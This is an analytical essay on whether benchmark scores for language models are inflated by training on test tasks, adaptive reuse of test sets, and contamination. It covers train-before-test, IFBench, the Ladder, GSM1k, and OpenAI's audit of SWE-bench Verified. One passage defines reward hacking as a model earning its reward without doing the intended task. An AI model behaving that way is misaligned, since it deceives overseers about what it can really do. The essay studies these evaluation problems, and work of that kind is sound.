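Giving models the same preparation before testing can also help with ablations. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about a twentieth of the compute they had needed without that training. A laboratory could therefore get useful MMLU results from much smaller models, though it would then be choosing its data by how well models perform after this training.

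### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training set, using up to 50,000 examples, and then tested each of the 1,464 resulting models on the test set of the same benchmark.

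Without this preparation, the average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. With it, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

This suggests that many apparent differences in models' strengths are differences in preparation. A statistical analysis of the scores also supports this. A single underlying factor, which largely follows pretraining compute, accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards.

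The choice of models and benchmarks probably makes the agreement stronger than it would be elsewhere. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the researchers excluded six where fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance because it failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Rankings of current frontier models on long agentic tasks might agree much less.

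Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential, which is what matters to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents. The ordinary score may be more informative for someone who uses a chatbot without fine-tuning it, if the test resembles their work, because that person benefits from whatever preparation the developer has already done.

### When the reward and the test use the same checker

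In reinforcement learning, an environment is the setting in which a model acts, together with the program that scores the result. Developers can use the same environment for training and testing. IFEval is a simple example. It adds requirements to ordinary requests, such as a maximum number of sentences, and a short program checks whether the answer meets them. A developer can also use that program to compute rewards during training. IFEval has only 25 kinds of requirement, so a developer can train a model on all of them.

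In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new kinds of verifiable instruction to test whether skill on the IFEval benchmark carries over. One instruction in their benchmark, IFBench, requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting, but some of it must come from difficulty, since they deliberately chose challenging requirements.

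Comparisons between models avoid this problem, because every model takes the same two tests. In the results that Ettinger and colleagues published with Olmo 3, five models scored between 85.3% and 86.5% on IFEval, but between 31.3% and 57.7% on IFBench, which tests how well models handle unfamiliar requirements.

The training experiments are more direct evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 kinds of requirement for training and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval scores, but the number included made less difference on IFBench. The numerical ranges within the requirements also mattered. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on IFEval's limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on IFEval's range. Training on a wider range that included IFEval's worked as well or better.

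Much of the skill transferred when the training was varied. The researchers started with a version of Tülu 3 8B already trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on the combined requirements raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

The same training lowered the model's score for chat answers on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices and required certain words to appear. The model repeated those words over and over and never addressed the question. When the researchers added a second reward for general quality, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench dropped back to 30%, erasing most of the gain in the new skill.

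Training and test environments for agents are harder to keep separate, because they can share software, tools and scoring conventions without sharing any questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared the instructions of 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents with those of 3,251 test tasks, including tasks from three versions of Terminal-Bench. It searched for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This can detect copied or paraphrased tasks, but it cannot detect an advantage from having practised with the same kind of checker, because the comparison leaves out the scoring criteria.

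### Is optimising for the suite just good engineering?

Developers can reasonably answer that models are supposed to get better at the tasks in the suite. If those tasks represent what users need, optimising for them is ordinary engineering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree, and call training on the test task "not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which better prepared runners for the thin air. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became common. They doubt that anyone could enforce a ban on training for benchmarks, so they would rather give every model the same training before comparing them.

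For athletes, the race itself is what counts, but a benchmark stands for a larger set of tasks. The defence therefore holds only as far as the gains extend to those tasks. Olmo 3's gains in mathematics and programming clearly extend beyond the questions that guided its development. Compared with its predecessor of the same size, the 32-billion-parameter base model gained 8.0 points on the mathematics tests used in development and 7.6 on the held-out DeepMind Math. In programming, it gained 19.2 points on the development tests and 13.6 on the held-out LBPP. However, the held-out tests closely resemble the development tests, and many things changed between the two models, so the data mix may account for only part of the gains.

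The defence is much weaker for the lead on MMLU. Few people need a chatbot to choose between lettered options, and the lead disappeared when the options were removed. For instruction following, the strength of the defence falls in between. People do ask for word limits and particular formats, and varied practice helped models meet new kinds of requirements. But the same training made the answers worse in other ways, which a suite containing only IFEval and IFBench would not have shown.

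A developer who relies on this defence therefore needs evidence from tasks that were not used in the optimisation, and such tasks are hard to keep in reserve. According to Ai2 (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a widely read combined score, in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* later listed a top score of 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. Models may have become much better at following unfamiliar instructions, or developers may have started to train on these 58 kinds of requirement as they had on IFEval's 25. Testing models on another set of new requirements would help to distinguish between these explanations.

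## Whether repeated use of the same tests inflates scores

A developer's published scores can be too high even if it never trains on anything that resembles a benchmark, simply because it picks the model with the best score. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally good, tests each of them once and publishes the highest result. The winner was probably lucky. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87σ too high. With the variation between runs that the Olmo 3 team measured, this comes to 2.8 points on GPQA but only 0.4 on MMLU:

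| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score | On GPQA (σ = 1.48), in points | On MMLU (σ = 0.22), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions tested but in direct proportion to the noise in the scores. Halving the noise therefore reduces inflation more than cutting the number of versions from 1,000 to 20.

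Real versions differ in quality, so choosing between them with a noisier test leads to less real improvement, even though the reported improvement is larger. Suppose the true scores of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of one point. On a test as noisy as GPQA, the highest-scoring version will on average appear 3.3 points better than the typical version, but only 1.0 point of that is real. On a test as stable as MMLU, it will appear 1.9 points better, and 1.8 points of that are real.

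A developer can remove most of this inflation by testing the winner again and publishing only the new result. Retesting doesn't remove any inflation that comes from the choice of questions. It also doesn't help readers if the developer publishes the first result anyway, or enters several versions in a public ranking such as Chatbot Arena and keeps the best.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, using five small image and language benchmarks and eight model designs for each. For every design, they trained 30 models with different settings, then compared the test scores of the model that did best on a separate validation set and the model that did best on the test set itself. They repeated this 30 times with new random splits of the data, training 36,000 models in total.

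Tuning on the test set raised the average score by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where scores varied by about a quarter of a point between runs. They were largest on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, where scores varied by about two points. When the researchers tuned all the designs on the test set, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places. But when they tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival that would otherwise have beaten them. Test-set tuning is therefore fairly harmless to a ranking if everyone does it to the same extent.

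Fregonara and colleagues picked their settings at random, whereas developers usually look at each result before deciding what to try next.

### Why learning from earlier scores is worse in theory

If a developer fixes a list of k models before seeing any scores, the risk from testing them all on the same n questions is easy to bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard result. The probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most:

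2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For a test of 10,000 questions, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a single model's score is within 1.4 points of its true value. The margin grows to 2.3 points for a thousand models and only 3.0 for a million.

This bound fails under adaptive reuse, where each new attempt depends on earlier scores, because the later models are no longer independent of the test questions. Blum and Hardt use an attack on a competition leaderboard to show how badly it can fail. The attacker submits lists of random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions, keeps every list that scores above 50%, and combines these lists by majority vote on each question. Each kept list has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

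Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 lists of random answers to a test of 4,000 two-choice questions. The best list would score about 52%. The majority vote of the lists that scored above 50% would score about 57% on the test, but only about 50% on new questions. The attack's gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so a hundred times as many submissions would multiply the gain by about ten. If the attacker chose all the submissions before seeing any scores, the error would grow only with √(log k / n).

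An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method can predict the labels better than chance. The analyst looks for features that correlate with the label in the training data, checks that the correlation also appears in the holdout data, and predicts the label by a vote of the 500 strongest features. Measured on the holdout data, these predictions are over 63% accurate, although their true accuracy is 50%. The score is inflated because the analyst's check, which seems like a sensible precaution, already used the holdout data to choose the features.

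A laboratory does something similar when it keeps every change that raises its benchmark average and then combines those changes in one model. It tries far fewer changes than the simulated analyst, and many of them have real effects, so the inflation should be much smaller. The theory gives a worst case, and only experiments can show how close developers come to it.

### Two ways to make a test reusable

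As a remedy, both papers propose giving the developer less information. In Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, a program hides the holdout data from the developer. The developer submits a model, and the program compares the model's average scores on the training and holdout data. If the scores differ by no more than a threshold, the program returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

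The developer can get m answers that are all within τ of the truth, except with probability β, if the number of holdout examples is at least of the order of:

n ≈ (ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The first factor is the sample size needed to test a fixed list of m models. The second is the increase needed when the developer chooses models based on earlier results, and it depends mainly on how often the developer may overfit the training data, not on how many models it tests. A developer who rarely overfits can therefore test a very large number of models. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

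The Ladder of Blum and Hardt is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a participant can improve by a margin of 0.01 at most about 100 times. The remaining submissions reveal only that they were not clear improvements, so the attacker in the earlier example can no longer tell which random lists scored slightly better by luck.

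With a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most of the order of:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a test of 4,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only 11%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for a fixed list of submissions, which leaves a gap between the Ladder's guarantee and what might be possible. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard but not for a developer who wants to know how much worse a failed experiment was. It also weakens when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

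Blum and Hardt suggest that their method may explain why reuse often does little harm in practice. Developers who use a test only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. A developer with a well-tuned suite can require a statistically significant improvement, which in that case would protect against adaptive overfitting as well as ordinary noise. However, laboratory engineers usually see every score and often the individual answers, which give them far more information than the Ladder would.

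### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle competitions

The first large checks came from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same sources, limited the ImageNet photographs to a similar period, and gave labellers the original instructions.

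Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The highest-scoring ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations: developers had adapted their models to the old images, the new images were harder, or the new sample had produced lower scores by chance. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point.

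To separate the other two explanations, the researchers compared older and newer models. The newer models lost less accuracy on the new images. If adaptation were the cause, they should have lost more, because their developers had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images was about 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points. The models ranked in almost the same order on both tests. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could restore the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

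This argument does not rule out inflation that affects all models equally, which is close to what Fregonara and colleagues later found. But the largest effect they found was 2.8 points, so such inflation is unlikely to explain a fall of 11 points.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

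In all but five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. The other five had very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the visible gaps in the largest competitions were only about one point. There were still more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so mild overfitting probably occurred. The researchers studied scores rather than changes of rank because nearly tied submissions can swap places through noise alone.

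Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Many language model benchmarks are far smaller. GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and AIME each have fewer than 200 questions. ImageNet may also have been unusually hard to overfit. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that test reuse does less damage when there are many possible answers, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while MMLU questions have four options. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation. Models often make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

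### Fresh questions for language models

Researchers training a model for ImageNet normally used a fixed training set, whereas developers of language models collect their own training text. When a language model does worse on fresh questions, the cause may therefore be contamination as well as repeated selection.

The best-controlled early replication was GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade-school math problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the problems without help from language models, then matched them to GSM8K by estimated number of steps and size of answer. They also checked that the new test was no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and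 4.1 old ones. Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models showed a drop, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests partial memorisation, although this probability explained only about a third of the variation in the drops. Overfitted models could still reason, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

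Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models were unaffected. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. The researchers favoured the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop in score, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone. If they are right, memorisation matters most on tests that are still difficult for a model.

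*VeRA* (2026), which tested 16 models on fresh versions of existing problems, supports this. On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points (95% confidence interval 11.4 to 17.0), and every model did worse. The same procedure barely changed the average on Beyond-AIME, the control, so the way the new versions were made is unlikely to explain 13.2 points of the drop. Accuracy fell only on hard problems that had circulated widely, and it fell twice as much for the AIME year that had been public longer.

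Other recent results are smaller or harder to interpret. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared models' scores on older papers from an Indian engineering entrance exam with their scores on the 2025 paper, which they could not have seen before May of that year. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 4.3 to 5.3 points lower on the 2025 paper, while open models scored up to 1.9 points higher. The 2025 paper had only 190 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and one year's exam can be harder than another's for strong models.

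*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported larger drops on programming tasks. It used MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the originals probably explains some of the drop, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Having people solve both versions, as was done for GSM1k, would help separate the two explanations.

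The same paper has more direct evidence of leakage. When asked to solve one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with their official solutions and a typo from the original. Across repeated trials, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, including the answers. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

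That calculation gives the lowest score the model could have got without the detected leaks, since it would surely have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. If each model could have earned about two thirds of its deducted points without seeing the questions, ERNIE would still be first. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but its effect on the ranking is uncertain. Memorisation can reverse a ranking, as *CoEval* (2026) showed by training a tiny model on 200 public science questions. The tiny model got all of them right, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini led by 81% to 74%.

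### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If leaked questions were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, keeping the questions private should help. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this with 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and these are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. They measured this with an index based on the scores of the top five models, s₁ to s₅:

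S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores. The index is near 1 when the five models are nearly tied. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. If private tests became saturated half as often as public ones, a group of four would still include at least one saturated test about two times in three. The study also used scores from a single point in time, so it measures how many benchmarks were saturated then, not how quickly they became saturated.

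Akhtar and colleagues found that age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of test size comes partly from the index's formula. To stop huge tests from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 87%, the index is 0.96 for a test of 100 questions and 0.64 for one of 10,000. Without this adjustment, the two scores on the larger test would be more than six standard errors apart if its questions were independent, enough to separate the models easily.

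The researchers suggest that years of optimisation against a fixed test push models' scores closer together, but acknowledge that their data cannot identify the cause. Older tests may be saturated because models have learned the skills the tests measure, which would be real progress. Faulty questions can also keep every model from rising above the same score. Keeping a test private would not prevent any of this, or stop developers from training on similar tasks or using the scores to choose between models. A study that followed public and private tests of the same kind from their release would be more informative.

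### Hardt on why flawed benchmarks drove progress

Moritz Hardt co-authored the Ladder and also worked on the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study. In an October interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he sets out the critics' case that benchmarks narrow research goals, reward gaming and distort the picture of what models can do, and that good results often do not carry over to the real world.

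Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet and competed over small improvements, although statisticians recommend withholding test data until the end of an analysis. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that, by the usual rules, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

Much of the explanation is that rankings are more reliable than scores. Hardt's 2024 conference lecture, *The emerging science of benchmarks*, included the validity of rankings beyond the original test among the findings that challenge conventional wisdom. A researcher choosing which method to build on needs the right order, and an error that raises every score by three points does not change it. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat the other ImageNet entries by so much that it set off the deep learning boom, and mild overfitting could not have changed the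 ranking. Benchmarks also gave researchers a shared way to settle arguments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites Hardt's description of this as an "iron rule", under which a new algorithm has to outperform the best existing one.

This is a good explanation of progress in image recognition, where competitors mostly used the same training data. It is less reassuring about language models because, as Hardt's own work on training on the test task shows, developers prepare for the same benchmark to very different degrees. The defence of rankings is also little help to anyone who needs to know how capable a model is, or how much it has improved in a year. According to Quanta Magazine, Hardt now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

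### What fresh questions cannot detect

A new test of the same kind can reveal that a developer has fitted its model to particular questions, but not that it has fitted the model to a type of question. GSM1k was written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, so a model trained on hundreds of thousands of similar word problems would gain about as much on one as on the other. The new test would show no overfitting, even if the model were no better at calculating the cost of a building project. Similarly, a new version of MMLU would probably have preserved the lead that newer models owed to its lettered options.

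To detect this kind of specialisation, a test has to change the task as well as the questions, as IFBench did with new kinds of instruction. But the more a new test differs from the old one, the harder it is to say why scores are lower. GSM1k's problems were demonstrably no harder than the originals, so a drop pointed to overfitting. With a new type of task, a drop could mean that the old score was misleading or that the new task is harder. Comparing several models on both tests helps, because added difficulty should affect models of similar ability about equally, while specialisation should hurt some of them much more than others.

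## Testimony and case reports from the frontier laboratories

Outsiders can retrain a small Olmo model or give an open model fresh questions, but cannot see which tests OpenAI, Anthropic or Google consult while training a model. The evidence on these companies comes from people who have worked in or near them, the companies' own documents, and a few cases where a test, a model or a test setup turned out to differ from what readers had assumed.

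### Accounts from people in and near the laboratories

The figure of about fifty prioritised evaluations comes from Lambert's 2026 lecture, which gives no source for it. Lambert had helped build a similar suite at Ai2, so the figure is an informed guess, and little would change if the true number were thirty or a hundred. His more important claim is that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out during development and which it used for hillclimbing. Readers could compare Olmo 3's gains on its development tests with its gains on held-out ones only because Ai2 had named both. A typical release announcement from a closed laboratory doesn't allow this comparison.

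A laboratory may ignore a test that another uses as its main measure. OpenAI published PRM800K, a dataset for training models to judge the steps of a mathematical solution. According to Interconnects, the dataset contained test problems from MATH because OpenAI was not evaluating against them. Other developers unknowingly cheated by training on the dataset and then reporting MATH scores.

Ilya Sutskever has had closer access than Lambert, although not recently. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he tried to explain why models do well on hard evaluations but still make elementary mistakes. His example was a coding assistant that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the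 first when it fixes the second.

Sutskever's explanation starts with reinforcement learning, where developers choose which tasks a model practises. "From what I hear", he said, all the companies have teams that produce new training environments. By his account, these teams want the model to do well on evaluations at release, so they take inspiration from the evaluations when they choose tasks. He thought they probably did this inadvertently, and that it "could explain a lot". He offered another explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded.

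These hedges matter because Sutskever left OpenAI before it released its first reasoning model, so what he knows about later practice is partly hearsay. His company is also looking for training methods that generalise better, so it benefits if people accept his diagnosis. He also oversimplifies when he contrasts reinforcement learning with pretraining, where he says developers simply used all the data. Ai2 used its evaluation suite to choose even the web topics for Olmo 3's pretraining.

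His account also assumes that models generalise poorly from what they practise. He compared them to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. If models generalised well, choosing tasks that resemble evaluations would do little harm. In the instruction-following experiments, practice transferred to new kinds of requirements but also made ordinary answers worse, so the assumption seems partly right.

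Patel, not Sutskever, suggested that researchers who focus too much on evaluations are doing "the real reward hacking". Reward hacking normally means that a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the intended task. The remark summarizes Sutskever's idea well, but Patel was reacting to what he had just heard and offered no further evidence. He did point out that developers could respond to the problem in two ways, by adding many more kinds of environment or by looking for a training method that helps models learn more from each one.

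Some public evidence suggests that training tasks and tests are converging. Lambert notes that they increasingly share the same code, and that the company Prime Intellect hosts a public collection of more than 2,500 environments that can serve as either. This makes it easy to train on something very close to a test, but it doesn't show how often the closed laboratories do so.

In July 2026 Herbie Bradley disagreed, arguing that the leading closed laboratories restrain overfitting with strict internal tests. This is plausible, because a company that relies on misleading scores will waste its computing budget, and the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop on the new grade-school math problems of GSM1k. But both Bradley's claim and Lambert's could be true, because the strict internal tests may be among the fifty evaluations on which engineers try to raise scores. The tests would then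 be part of the development suite and provide no independent check.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI gave an unusually clear view of one internal measurement in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before the training of GPT-4 was complete, the company predicted its final loss, or prediction error, on a dataset made from OpenAI's own code. It trained much smaller models with the same method and fitted the curve:

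L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, L is the loss, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI said it looked at loss because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. At least one closed laboratory therefore chose a metric for the reason Ai2 later gave for using bits-per-byte.

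OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and showed the result for the third-easiest group. The predictions were almost as good for most other groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI has not published comparable detail about how it chose GPT-4's training data.

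Later statements confirm that evaluations influence more than release announcements. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for testing before, during and after training. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* acknowledged that faulty evaluations can misrepresent capabilities and affect "research priorities". This is a direct admission that scores help steer research at a closed laboratory, but OpenAI does not say which ones or how strongly.

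The companies also publish some scores from private tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had made or checked the test. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 also included an internal coding evaluation, on which Anthropic compared the model only with its predecessor. These scores confirm that strict internal tests could exist, as Bradley says, but readers cannot judge how strict these tests are.

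Individual cases can show in more detail how one step in the loop between evaluation and training works, but they can't show how common a practice is, because each became public for an unusual reason. OpenAI audited a test that it had helped to make. Meta released a model that outsiders could compare with the version it had entered in a public ranking. The operator of ARC-AGI-3 publishes results for two different setups. A laboratory that changed a private test or quietly discarded a model that scored badly by chance would leave outsiders no similar evidence, and nobody knows how many such decisions turned out well.

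### How OpenAI repaired and then dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an altered version of SWE-bench, a test that takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the project's code, and has to write a patch. Automatic tests that the model doesn't see then check the patch, some for whether it fixes the bug and others for whether it breaks anything else.

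OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming capable of dangerous autonomous work, and worried that the benchmark underestimated them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that many tasks were close to impossible. In one task, the software ignored a setting that users could change. To pass, a model had to add a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

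OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and the company discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI assembled the final 500 from the rest, including as many of the longer tasks as possible. With the best available harness, the same GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

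Part of this increase could have come from easier tasks. Fewer than 10% of the tasks in the new set would take a developer more than an hour, compared with about 22% in the original. OpenAI therefore compared scores within groups of tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores still rose, most clearly in the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks. This supports OpenAI's view that the filter mainly removed faulty tasks rather than hard ones.

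But the filter also discarded tasks that worked. About 31.7% of the original tasks survived, and if GPT-4o solved a third of those, they account for about 10.5 points of its original 16. The other 5.5 points must have come from tasks that the reviewers rejected, so by this rough estimate they rejected about a third of the tasks GPT-4o could solve. OpenAI accepted that its rule probably rejected too many tasks, because it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

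Removing impossible tasks from a benchmark can double a model's score without making the benchmark better at comparing training runs. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 600 of them impossible. Two models disagree on 80 tasks, and the better one solves 50 of these while the other solves 30. The better model leads by 2 points on the full benchmark and 5 points on the 400 possible tasks, but both leads are about 2.2 standard errors, because tasks that both models always fail add nothing to a paired comparison. By dropping them, the developer gets the same information from 40% as many tasks and can use the saved compute for more possible tasks or more runs. OpenAI also helped build a more reliable harness, which should have reduced the noise from tests that failed for technical reasons.

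In 2024, Interconnects cited OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified as an example of a laboratory changing an evaluation to suit its needs. The example fits, but OpenAI described its need as measuring risk. Its announcement did not mention choosing between training runs, although a cheaper and more reliable test would have helped with that too.

OpenAI had selected the repaired benchmark's 500 tasks to improve its own risk assessments, but the benchmark soon became an industry standard. Ganhotra writes that its scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales presentations and executive briefings, and cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

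In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

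The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks required a particular implementation. One task was to have a program read Python type hints, but the tests tried to load a function called get_annotation. The instructions never mentioned that name, so a working solution failed if its function was called something else. The tests for another 18.8% checked for things that weren't in the instructions. In one case, the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three even though the task description included only one.

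About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. This ceiling is a good explanation for the slowdown. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because three reviewers had already checked each one. OpenAI's audit suggests this confidence was misplaced, though some of the difference may come from how strictly each group judged faults.

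However, OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would mostly miss tests that were too lenient, because a model passes those. Auditors who select tasks this way will tend to conclude that scores understate models' abilities.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which makes models look better than they are. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called edit_only that was not clearly specified in the instructions. The model's written reasoning included a note that this option might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail that could only have come from later documents.

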